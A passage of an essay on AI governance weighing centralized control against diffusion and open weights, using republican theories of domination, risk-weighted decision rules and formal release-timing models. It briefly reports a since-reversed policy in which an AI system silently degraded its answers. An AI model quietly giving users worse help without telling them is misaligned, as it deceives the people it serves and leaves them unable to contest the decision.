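The break-even sum can include this reason. Ada thought tyranny and catastrophe equally bad, so her expected loss was 0.06 without centralization and 0.05 with it. Let *d* stand for how bad it is, on the same scale, to live under uncontrolled power that nobody abuses. Unlike tyranny, this loss is certain once the project has the power, so Ada adds all of *d* to her expected loss with centralization and gets 0.05 + *d*. She should now oppose centralization if *d* is more than 0.01, that is, if she thinks dependence on a well-behaved controller is more than a hundredth as bad as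 the catastrophe.

If someone then proved to her that the project would never become tyrannical, her loss with centralization would fall to 0.02 + *d*, and she would support centralization unless *d* was above 0.04. If she put *d* at 0.05, she would still oppose it despite the proof.

Some republicans would reject this sum. Rainer Forst suggests treating non-domination as a limit on what we may do to people, so a benefit elsewhere doesn't by itself justify crossing it. Ada and Forst could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to do the sum.

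Pettit distinguishes being under someone's power now from the chance that someone will acquire such power later. He thinks that chance should worry us only to the extent that it is probable. No AI project yet has the power the argument describes, so anyone who uses the argument to oppose founding one needs to forecast what it would become.

### Whether only the probability of interference matters

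The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think the older idea of freedom, as the absence of interference, can explain what is wrong with the slave's position. As Carter and Shnayderman point out, liberals already count some interference that never happens as a limit on freedom, including interference that would follow if the person acted differently. A slave who stays put may meet no resistance, but he is unfree to leave if his master would drag him back.

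A kind master might let his slave do whatever the slave tried to do. According to Goldwater, Carter and Kramer concede that whether the slave suffers interference is then an empirical question about likelihood. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, considers two reasons why republicans and liberals may still agree about who is free. One is that power and interference may be fundamentally the same thing, and the other is that they may be different things that usually occur together.

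If Carter and Kramer are right, the objection to centralized AI becomes largely factual. A long record of restraint would be evidence that the controller was unlikely to interfere, and therefore that people were fairly free.

Suppose one AI controller has a 1% chance each year of wanting to silence its critics, and nothing would stop it. A second has a 10% chance each year of wanting to, but the courts would block nine attempts in ten. Under both, the critics' risk of being silenced is 1% a year. Someone who cares only about the probability of interference should think the two groups of critics equally free. Republicans such as Lovett and Pettit would say the second group is freer, because the courts give it some protection if the controller turns hostile, while the first group has none.

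Lovett and Pettit therefore do care about probability. They want anyone who tries to interfere to be as unlikely as possible to succeed. But they don't think people are protected just because a powerful person probably won't want to interfere. A slave who charms his master is less likely to be whipped, but the master can still whip him if he chooses.

Someone who sees no difference between the two controllers disagrees with Pettit in a way that no study of AI companies could settle. The disagreement may make little practical difference, though, because controllers retire, lose elections or sell their companies, and nobody can be very confident about what the next one will want. It is easier to examine whether a court could stop them. Someone who agreed with Carter but doubted the 1% figure for the kindly controller would therefore also have a reason to prefer the courts.

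### Whether anyone can escape domination

In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) argues that republicans ask for something nobody can have. They rely on the people to control the state, ultimately by being ready to resist it. But people strong enough to stop a government are also strong enough to attack any individual. If only their self-restraint prevents this, the individual is at their mercy, and republicans don't accept self-restraint as protection.

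Simpson imagines a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom can interfere with him together, though none can alone. He thinks the slave is still unfree, because the slave would be wise to stay in their favor. The same goes for everyone who lives among other people, including kings and presidents. Simpson concludes that freedom must depend partly on our fellow citizens' virtue.

If every arrangement leaves people at someone's mercy, the objection to centralized AI would be much weaker, because domination would be no special reason to avoid a single project.

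Lovett and Pettit reply that a group has the power to interfere only if its members could act together as things stand, which requires them to know of one another's wish to interfere and of a way to do it. Any two of a jogger's neighbors might be able to overpower her in the park, but two strangers who wanted to would probably never find each other. But the white customers of a café in the early twentieth-century American South dominated a Black customer if each knew that the others would help throw him out, even while they left him alone.

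Pettit adds that the people can control a government by following plans they already have, such as voting, suing and protesting, without having any plan to attack an individual. Similarly, drivers together avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, without having a joint plan to run down cyclists.

The reply works well for large populations but is less reassuring for small groups. Lovett and Pettit admit that three masters might find it so easy to team up that the slave would have good reason to fear them, although they say this is not yet domination. Frontier AI looks more like the three masters than the jogger's neighborhood, because the heads of a few companies could quickly agree to refuse the same customer. Dividing control among three or four developers therefore protects people only if something, such as competition law, stops them from acting together.

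Niko Kolodny doubts that non-domination explains the complaint. In a 2023 book that Pettit answers at length, Kolodny argues that we object to being another person's inferior. By Pettit's account of the book, one person is inferior to another only if the more powerful one uses or welcomes the power, or the weaker one submits to it. Inferiority is less objectionable if the weaker person can easily get away, or if the two are equals in other ways. Only human beings can be superior in this sense, so the complaint against an AI project would be about the people who run it.

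Pettit replies with the example of Nora and Torvald, the wife and husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald wished Nora well and regretted the power the law gives him over her, Kolodny's complaint might disappear, but Nora would still depend on his goodwill. People would likewise depend on the goodwill of an AI executive who hated having so much power. Pettit's account also fits Konwinski's complaint better, because Konwinski objected to who was making the decision, not to being looked down on.

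### Checks that an outsider can observe

Facts about institutions can answer the objection, though good results don't. In *On the Promotion of Liberty*, Pettit (2010) agrees with his critics that finding the institutions that best protect freedom takes empirical research. His 2026 paper describes three kinds of uncontrolled power that a state might have, and each suggests something to look for in an AI controller.

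| Power | Pettit's remedy for a state | What to look for in an AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| To keep people from leaving | A constitutional right to leave | Whether customers can move their work to another supplier |
| To treat similar people differently | General, public rules and independent courts | Whether a developer can appeal against a refusal to a judge, and sometimes wins |
| To impose whatever general rules it likes | Elections, public scrutiny of appointments, lawsuits and protest | Whether the people affected can remove those in charge or change the rules |

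Amodei's licensing plan does fairly well at preventing unequal treatment, since it limits the government to four grounds for blocking a model and includes protections against favoritism. Anthropic's policy of silently degrading answers would have done badly, because users can't contest a decision they don't know about. A single project might begin with good safeguards, but Hadshar and Davidson worried that it could abandon them. If its directors could do so at will, the safeguards would not control the directors.

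Pettit also offers a test based on what people can reasonably believe when a decision goes against them. They should have good reason to think it was just "tough luck", and that the rules would have produced the same result even if the officials had borne them no ill will. A start-up could believe this if its model failed a published test that its largest competitor's model had also failed, but hardly if the government kept failing models made by the government's critics.

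Checks on power don't have to come from the law. Pettit allows that the prospect of disgrace can sometimes be enough to restrain the powerful. Anthropic reversed its policy when researchers objected. If companies reliably gave way to such criticism, that would be a real check on them, but one reversal isn't enough evidence that they do.

### Companies and armed individuals as masters

Republicans worry about private power as well as state power. Pettit's examples include an employer who can fire people for their political opinions, corporations with power over consumers, and a mugger, whose power may last only a few minutes. Without criminal law, people would live at the mercy of anyone stronger. A state that restrains the strong can therefore make people freer, provided that the people control the state.

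Republicans also have a reason to restrict some open-weight models. If a downloaded model let a hobbyist make a pandemic virus, and the hobbyist knew it, everyone else's safety would depend on the hobbyist's goodwill. They would be unfree in the republican sense even if the hobbyist never made the virus. A peaceful decade would not answer this objection, just as it would not answer the objection to a single project.

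Zuckerberg hopes that many AI systems, controlled by many different people, will check one another. That would protect a weak person only if the checks were reliable. An ordinary user's AI may be little use against an opponent with thousands of times as many chips, and Amodei thinks open weights shift power toward whoever owns the most chips.

Open release has one advantage republicans should value, since a company can't take back weights it has published. This protects users better than any promise about access would, even if the company's owners change their minds. It is a strong reason to publish a model that poses little danger to third parties.

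The objection therefore doesn't favor any particular number of developers. A licensing agency that courts and voters can overrule may dominate people less than three unregulated companies do. A single project that answers to nobody would probably be worse than either.

### The One Ring

One argument against a single AGI project is that it would be like the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. The ring could give its owner power over the whole world, and some of the wisest characters refuse it for fear of what it would do to them. The argument mixes claims about consequences with claims about standing, meaning people's position relative to one another whatever the outcome.

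| Claim | About | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Power corrupts people by freeing them from the pressure to treat others well | Consequences | Evidence that leaders who faced little pressure still behaved well |
| A very powerful project attracts people who want power | Consequences | A way of choosing leaders that keeps such people out |
| Well-meaning leaders may justify terrible acts as safer | Consequences | Outsiders who can veto such acts |
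| Everyone else lives at the project's mercy, even if it is kind | Standing | Limits that the leaders can't remove |
| Suddenly taking power from everyone else wrongs them, even if many are glad afterward | Standing | Their agreement beforehand |

Having several competing projects might weaken most of these worries, unless the projects colluded. Letting other companies adapt and sell a central project's models would help less, because those companies would also depend on the project's goodwill as long as it could end the arrangement.

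The claim about agreement goes beyond Pettit's because it concerns how someone gets power. People who make this claim tend to accept selling goods as a fair way to gain influence. For Pettit, a company that won all its customers honestly could still dominate them if nothing limited what it did next. An international project that citizens had voted for would satisfy the demand for agreement, but it would meet Pettit's standard only if the citizens could still control it after the vote.

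### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether superintelligent AI should make decisions for people. Madison Mills's Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. They reasoned that refusing becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person. Supporters compare this to giving up driving when self-driving cars become safer.

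Mills also quoted Amodei as saying in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, although Amodei had said that people should keep control of many decisions even if they make worse ones. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Amanda Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) in Newsweek. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting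 it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post didn't address his earlier remarks on the subject.

The employees' reasoning, as Mills reports it, relies entirely on good results, so it is a case for a kindly master. Elon Musk's prediction that people will become "like pet Labradors" describes the same relationship, because a pet can have a pleasant life. Amodei's denial is close to what a republican would say. He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy and said that efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination.

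His distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but the test for republicans would be whether people can take the decision back. Someone who lets a car drive itself can stop using it, much as Andrea can get her key back with a day's notice. Mills notes that in 2024 Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they judge worth rewarding in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. If nobody could overrule those systems, people would depend on them for a living, however much they received.

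Kolodny would not call an AI system anyone's superior, because it isn't a human being. Pettit's definition of an agent is broader and covers any system that reliably pursues goals in varied circumstances, guided by its picture of its surroundings. He applies it to town councils and lifeguards, but it also seems to fit a superintelligent AI.

People could also lose control without formally handing it over. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Voters might then still have the legal right to overrule an AI system but not know when to use it.

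Calls for "human control" also leave open which humans would have it. If OpenAI or Meta alone controlled a superintelligent system, and no court or voter could overrule the company, humans would be in control, but a few of them would dominate almost everyone else.

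## How much risk to accept when the probabilities are agreed

Two people can agree on how likely each outcome of an AI policy is, and on how good or bad it would be, and still choose different policies because one is more cautious. The break-even sum left out this kind of disagreement.

An invented example compares diffusion, which spreads advanced AI among many developers and users, with central control. Diffusion has a 95% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 5% chance of a catastrophe that leaves a future worth 0. Central control has a 99% chance of leading to a good future, but that future is worth only 93 because central control gives up some of the benefits. Multiplying each value by its probability gives an expected value of 95 for diffusion and 92.07 for central control. Someone who goes by expected value should choose diffusion, even if central control were certain to succeed,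 because central control would still be worth only 93.

A more cautious person could resist this conclusion because extra benefits matter less the more we already have, because bad outcomes deserve extra weight, or because nobody really knows the probabilities.

### Diminishing value

An extra $10,000 usually matters less to a millionaire than to someone with nothing. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, allows for this by replacing amounts of money with utility, a measure of how much the person values them. If *p*₁ is the probability of outcome *x*₁, and so on, the expected utility is

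EU = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …

Suppose 100 and 93 are amounts of wealth, and utility is the square root of wealth. Diffusion then has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10, or 9.50, and central control has 0.99 × 9.64, or 9.55. Central control now does better, because the last 7 units of wealth add little utility.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) used this theory to ask how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. The answer depends heavily on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a curvature of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Above 1, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption would have only finite value.

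In his simpler model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, and each year of use carries a 1% risk of extinction. He assumes that Americans today value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with further growth, and they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. With a curvature of 1, they should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and they have accepted a 33% chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance, and with a curvature of 3 they should accept only 2%. If the yearly risk were 2%, they should not use the AI at all at any of these curvatures.

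Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction at the start. He also considers the case where AI halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the largest risk worth accepting in each case.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
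| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If the curvature of utility is 2 or 3, longer lives justify far more risk than infinite riches do, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. So two people with the same values could disagree about whether to accept a 10% risk because one expects AI to cure aging and the other expects it to make better consumer goods.

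Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration, and he leaves out the option of waiting while safety research makes AI less dangerous. In his models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though he notes that many people would disagree.

He asks whether to use AI, not who should control it, but his results bear on what people would lose under central control. Someone whose utility function has high curvature should hardly mind if a licensing agency mainly slowed the growth of consumption, but should mind a great deal if it delayed cures.

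### Extra weight on worse outcomes

Suppose that 100 and 93 measure how good the two futures are, with diminishing value already taken into account. On the usual reading of expected utility theory, a rational person must then choose diffusion. The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017) disagrees in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, arguing that a rational person may care more about what happens if things go badly than if they go well.

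Her rule starts from the worst outcome, since we will get at least that. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted according to the chance of getting it. If *u*₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, *u*₂ that of the next worst, and *P*₂ the chance of doing at least as well as *u*₂, the risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*P*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*P*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

The function *r* (unrelated to the *r* in the break-even sum) describes the person's risk attitude. It runs from 0 for an impossible improvement to 1 for a certain one, and it never falls as the chance of improvement rises. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the rule is the same as expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an improvement with a 50% chance gets a weight of only 25%, so the person is cautious.

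In the example, the worst outcome is 0 under both policies. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², diffusion scores 0.95² × 100, or 90.25, and central control scores 0.99² × 93, or 91.15. The cautious person therefore chooses central control, using the same probabilities and values as the person who chose diffusion.

But whoever held central control might become a tyrant, which would also be a disaster. If tyranny also counts as 0, and the risk of it lowers the chance of success from 99% to 95%, central control's score falls to 0.95² × 93, or 83.93, and the cautious person now chooses diffusion. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², central control is the better choice only if the combined chance of catastrophe or tyranny under it is below about 1.5%.

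Caution alone therefore doesn't favor either side when each side fears a catastrophe. In Ada and Ben's choice, the probabilities they agreed on gave a break-even ratio of 1.5. If they both used *r*(*p*) = *p*² instead of expected value, the ratio would be 1.48, because the rule gives more weight to both the catastrophe and the tyranny, and the two effects almost cancel out.

Buchak (2019) points out in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* that risk attitudes matter most in choices we make only once. A cautious person might take $4 over a single coin flip that pays $10 on heads, but hardly anyone would take $4 per flip over a long series of them, which is almost certain to average about $5 each. Risk attitudes still matter for AI, even though companies release models all the time, because later successes can't offset an irreversible catastrophe. If each release carries a 1% chance of catastrophe,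 ten releases carry a chance of nearly 10%.

### When the probabilities are ranges

So far everyone has known the probabilities. Many people also dislike ambiguity, meaning that they would rather take a chance they know than one they don't. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, describes a common way to represent this. A person considers all the probabilities that seem reasonable, works out the lowest and highest expected utility they allow, and takes a weighted average:

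value = (1 − *α*) × lowest EU + *α* × highest EU

Someone who dislikes ambiguity has an *α* below 0.5. This attitude is independent of their attitude to risk, so a person can willingly take risks when the odds are known but be cautious when they are unknown.

Suppose that diffusion's chance of success is somewhere between 85% and 97%, while central control's is known to be 99%. With an *α* of 0.25, diffusion is worth 0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × 97, or 88, and central control is worth 92.07. If central control's chance is also uncertain, somewhere between 85% and 99%, its value falls to 82.3 and diffusion is worth more. People who dislike ambiguity will tend to favor whichever policy they think they understand better, so someone who has studied governments will tend to favor a different policy from someone who has studied viruses.

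The break-even ratio also becomes a range. If centralizing cuts the risk of catastrophe by 3 points but could raise the risk of tyranny by anything from 1 to 6 points, the ratio lies between 0.5 and 3. Someone who thinks tyranny is ten times as bad as catastrophe would still choose not to centralize, but Ada, who thinks they are equally bad, can't tell which option is better because her ratio of 1 falls within the range.

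In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability of an AI catastrophe hides how much of it rests on evidence. His example is a die with three hidden sides and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. Only one side is known to have a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which he calls Belief. As many as four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. Someone who judged by the visible sides alone would put the probability at 1/3.

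Lohn suggests dividing an expert's confidence about an AI catastrophe into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The first part is the Belief, and the first and third together are the Plausibility. To get a probability, he leaves out the ignorance and divides the first part by the sum of the first two.

Two experts who both say 5% may therefore mean different things. One might assign 0.05 to catastrophe, 0.95 to no catastrophe and leave 0 uncommitted, because she thinks she has all the evidence she needs. The other might assign 0.001 and 0.019 and leave 0.98 uncommitted, because he thinks he knows almost nothing. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 5% for the first and 98% for the second. The second expert has much more reason to pay for research before deciding, and should expect to change his mind. Lohn also shows the reverse,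 that groups whose estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of 250 could have the same Belief.

His method has problems, which he acknowledges. Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability, so analysts cannot simply put them into the formula for ambiguity. Competing rules for combining experts' answers can also give very different results. If one expert gives catastrophe a 15% chance and another gives it 20%, and both assign the rest to safety, the combined Plausibility of catastrophe is about 4% under one rule and 32% under another. His two extra questions still seem worth asking, which are how strong the evidence is for the danger and how strong it is against. They would be just as useful for tyranny as for pandemics.

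### The precautionary principle

When the evidence is this thin, people often appeal to the precautionary principle. A mild version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, in the Wingspread Declaration issued by a group of scientists, officials and activists in 1998, calls for precautions even when nobody has established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

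The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), objects that the strong version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each creates some risk. Applied to AI, it would forbid publishing a powerful model's weights, since someone might use them to make a virus. It would also forbid giving a single project control, since the project might become tyrannical, and stopping AI research, since people might die of diseases that AI could have cured.

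Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people consider some risks and overlook others. People notice losses more than missed gains, and they worry much more about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about those that don't, such as heat waves. In the AI debate, someone thinking about pandemics could appeal to precaution to argue for central control, while someone thinking about dictators could appeal to it to argue against central control.

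Buchak's replacement avoids this problem by weighing every outcome while giving the worst ones extra weight. In her simplified climate example, unrestricted industry brings a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 to future people and otherwise a benefit of 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance to 1% but gives up the benefit. Expected value slightly favors industry, at −25 against −100. With the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*^2.5, the scores are about −764 for industry and −248 for limits, so a cautious person should favor limits. The answer is clear because limiting emissions makes the one disaster less likely without creating another, whereas central control of AI might create another.

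*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes people who concentrate on the worst case because they can't assign exact probabilities from people who would do so even if they could. Better evidence should gradually make the first group less cautious, or more cautious about something else, but it may not change the second group's attitude at all.

### Taking a risk and imposing it on others

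People may take risks for themselves that they may not take for others. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) gives the example of an acquaintance whose shoulder pain is equally likely to come from a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle much worse. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle a little. He could reasonably choose heat for himself, but if you don't know how he feels about risk, you should choose ice for him. Buchak concludes that when we decide for others, we should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be, unless we know that their own attitude to risk is different. In her view, we shouldn't take a risk for someone just because most people would take it, if a sizable minority would not.

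Releasing open-weight models and centralizing AI in a single project both impose risks on people who never agreed to them. An open-weight model could help someone start a pandemic that kills people who have never used AI, and a single project could come to rule people who had no say in founding it. A developer's own willingness to take risks is therefore a poor reason to choose either policy. But Buchak's principle doesn't settle which one to choose, because even a very cautious decision depends on how likely each disaster is.

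Other philosophers disagree about whose attitude to risk should count. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another (2022)* describes three main answers: the person deciding may use any rational attitude, must use one particular attitude, or must defer to the people affected. Luc Bovens thinks it is reasonable to be more cautious on other people's behalf than they would be for themselves. For public risks, Tobey Scharding proposes using the average attitude in the population. H. Hecht argues that a gamble on others' behalf can be acceptable if it gives them a chance of a minimally decent life. That might apply to someone dying of a disease that only a more capable AI could cure.

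The choice of whom to ask also matters. Jones points out that the poor should accept more risk for growth than the rich, because extra consumption benefits them more. If so, the American public would be the wrong group to ask about a risk the whole world will share.

Deferring to everyone can also lead to strange results. Suppose a coin flip decides how two policies turn out for Cara, who is cautious, and Dan, who likes risk.

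| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | Cara 50, Dan 100 | Cara 50, Dan 0 |
| Policy B | Cara 76, Dan 76 | Cara 26, Dan 26 |

If Cara uses *r*(*p*) = *p*², she values A at 50 and B at 38.5. If Dan uses the square root of *p*, he values A at 70.7 and B at 61.4. Both prefer A. But however the coin lands, B gives a larger total and a more equal division, so a government that defers to them will choose a policy that is certain to turn out worse on both counts. Ittay Nissan-Rozen and Jonathan Fiat take conflicts like this as some support for using a single attitude to risk in public decisions, at least sometimes, and for making it either neutral or cautious.

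### Whether a risk attitude can be mistaken

Buchak thinks people can be consistent and still unreasonably cautious, like someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident. Someone who rejects a policy as too risky can therefore be open to criticism. As a rough guess, she puts the limit of reasonable caution near caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. Someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*² cares three times as much, which is well within the limit. She sees little hope of settling disagreements within that limit by argument.

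Defenders of expected utility think extra caution is a mistake once utility measures everything we care about. One of their arguments is that cautious people can end up accepting a series of choices that together guarantee a loss. Buchak replies that none of their arguments succeeds. If she is wrong, the person in the example who chose central control, by 91.15 to 90.25, made an error of reasoning and did not merely have different values.

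The best-known evidence for her view is a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to the amounts of money fits both preferences, because the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each side. Buchak's rule can fit both, and she thinks both are reasonable. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* notes that critics question whether her rule explains them.

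Her rule is harder to defend when she extends it from one person to society. She argues that we should choose social arrangements as cautious people would if they didn't know who they would be. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* objects that her approach recommends some choices that every rational individual would reject, and others that guarantee a worse distribution. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, also rejects her assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. These objections count against using her rule to design institutions, but not necessarily against one person being cautious about AI.

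People can fairly expect one another to apply the same attitude to risk to both options, whatever that attitude is. Suppose that central control has a 98% chance of success and diffusion still has 95%. Someone who uses *r*(*p*) = *p*² for both should choose diffusion, by 90.25 to 89.32. Someone who uses it for diffusion but judges central control by its expected value will choose central control, by 91.14 to 90.25. The second person might describe this choice as cautious, though they are applying caution only to the risk of disaster under diffusion.

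## Formal models of restricting or releasing AI models

The calculations so far assumed the effects of centralizing AI, such as a 3-point cut in the risk of catastrophe, without explaining what would cause them. Some researchers have built formal models to calculate such effects from more basic factors, like how long a hacker would need to find another AI model as good as the one a company withholds. They use these models to compare restricting access to an AI model with publishing its weights.

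### Risk compared with what

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes judging open release by its marginal risk, which is the risk that public weights add beyond that already posed by closed models or older technology, such as web search. An analyst first identifies a threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk and defenses that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions.

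Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They also applied the steps to two threats themselves. They found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, which open models had already produced in huge numbers. They found little marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, because hackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. This finding dates from February 2024 and assumes that the offense-defense balance wouldn't change dramatically as models improved, so anyone who relies on it now has to check that assumption again.

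A developer can't decide whether to publish a model from marginal risk alone. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, their framework provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it leaves out what people lose when a developer withholds a model. It also has the same weakness as the rule that compared each new model with what was available the day before, so Bengio and colleagues say companies or regulators must first decide how much total risk is tolerable.

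### Who restriction delays

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds up benefits and risks and asks which policy gives society the most welfare. The sum covers three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as foreign intelligence agencies, can get around restrictions. Opportunistic adversaries mostly can't, and will misuse only what is easy to get. Defenders include the many volunteers and small organizations that maintain software.

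A developer with a powerful new AI model can choose among four policies:

- controlled access, where the developer runs the model and decides who may use it
- a defender-first window, where selected defenders get the model at once and everyone else gets the weights later
- safeguarded open weights, which refuse some requests by default, although skilled users can remove the refusals
- minimally restricted open weights

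Under controlled access, people may still find a substitute, another source of the same capability that is good enough for their purpose. They could steal the weights, buy access through a middleman, train a copy on the model's answers or wait for a rival to publish something similar. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The baseline uses illustrative rather than measured rates. Sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 0.95 per year and wait about 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years.

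Commey also discounts the future at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year, so a year of access counts for less the later it comes. The expected access a group gets under restriction, in discounted years, is

access = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This gives adversaries 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90. If everyone had the model from the start, both would have 2.86. Under the formula, the group with the higher λ always has more access, so restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster.

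Release would raise a group's chance of having the capability by e^(−λ*t*), the chance that the group would otherwise still have no substitute after *t* years. After one year, the increase would be 39 percentage points for adversaries, 50 for defenders, and nearly 100 for opportunists, who had almost no chance of finding a substitute. The capability may also be more useful for attack than for defense. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but release still adds more to the adversaries' power because the capability is five times as useful to them.

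An access advantage for adversaries therefore doesn't prove that release is better. Suppose that sophisticated adversaries would do harm worth 100 if they had the capability from today, and that release has other advantages worth 40 after subtracting the harm that opportunists would do. If adversaries could never find a substitute, control would prevent harm worth 100 and forgo the advantages worth 40, so control would be better. If they can find one, some of that harm happens anyway. In the simplest version of Commey's model, the share that still happens is λ/(λ + ρ), which is 73% at the baseline rate of 0.95. Control then prevents harm worth only 27, which is less than 40, so release is better.

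The two policies are equally good when 60% of the harm would happen anyway, which requires a λ of 0.525, or an average wait of about 1.9 years. Release is better if sophisticated adversaries would find a substitute sooner than that on average, and control is better if they would take longer. Such a threshold doesn't always exist. If release's other effects were harmful on balance, because of opportunists or permanent losses, control would be better however quickly sophisticated adversaries found a substitute. If those other effects were worth more than 100, release would be better even if sophisticated adversaries never found one.

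The rates may change with policy. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restriction pushes people toward smugglers, foreign suppliers and other unsupervised channels. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, for example, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of them. If tighter control makes adversaries try harder, it raises their λ and prevents less harm than Commey's formula suggests.

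Substitutes may also become easier to make. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) compare a developer whose spending on computing more than triples every year with one that always spends $1,000. The first developer's lead grows at first, then shrinks, because each increase in computing improves performance by less. The three researchers are unsure whether this holds for the now-common models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves.

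### A head start for defenders

A defender-first window is meant to help defenders without helping attackers. It works only if the selected defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of such a head start is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. The fraction is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit, and the part in brackets is the chance that somebody finishes before the window closes.

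If defenders need two years on average to deploy protection (μ = 0.5) and adversaries need three months to find a substitute (λ = 4), a one-year window has only an 11% chance of giving defenders a head start. Making the window longer hardly helps, because even an endless one would raise the chance only to 11.1%. In Commey's baseline, defenders need about five months (μ = 2.5), adversaries need about a year (λ = 0.95), and the window is 1.72 years, which gives a 72% chance.

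In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about such windows. They model a race over each software flaw. An attacker must find the flaw and write code to exploit it. A defender must find it, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about 9 weeks for everyone to install it. At their estimated success rates for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, an attacker needs about 7 weeks on average, and a defender needs about 10 just to ship the patch. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attack takes nearly 12 weeks and the defender usually ships first.

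When the success rates varied within their uncertainty, a defender-first window was the best policy in 80% to 95% of cases for each of four pairs of successive AI models. For Mythos Preview, the best window was about 168 days, which cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. The success rates are weak estimates because they came from GPT-5.1 playing the parts of five security experts. Nobody has measured what delay costs a developer, and the best window length depends on that cost.

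Landolt and colleagues also assume that attackers stay one generation behind until the window closes. Commey's formula shows how much this assumption matters. If defenders deploy at the baseline rate, a 168-day window has a 68% chance of giving them a head start when adversaries can't find a substitute. The chance falls to 58% if adversaries take about a year on average to find one, and to 37% if they average three months.

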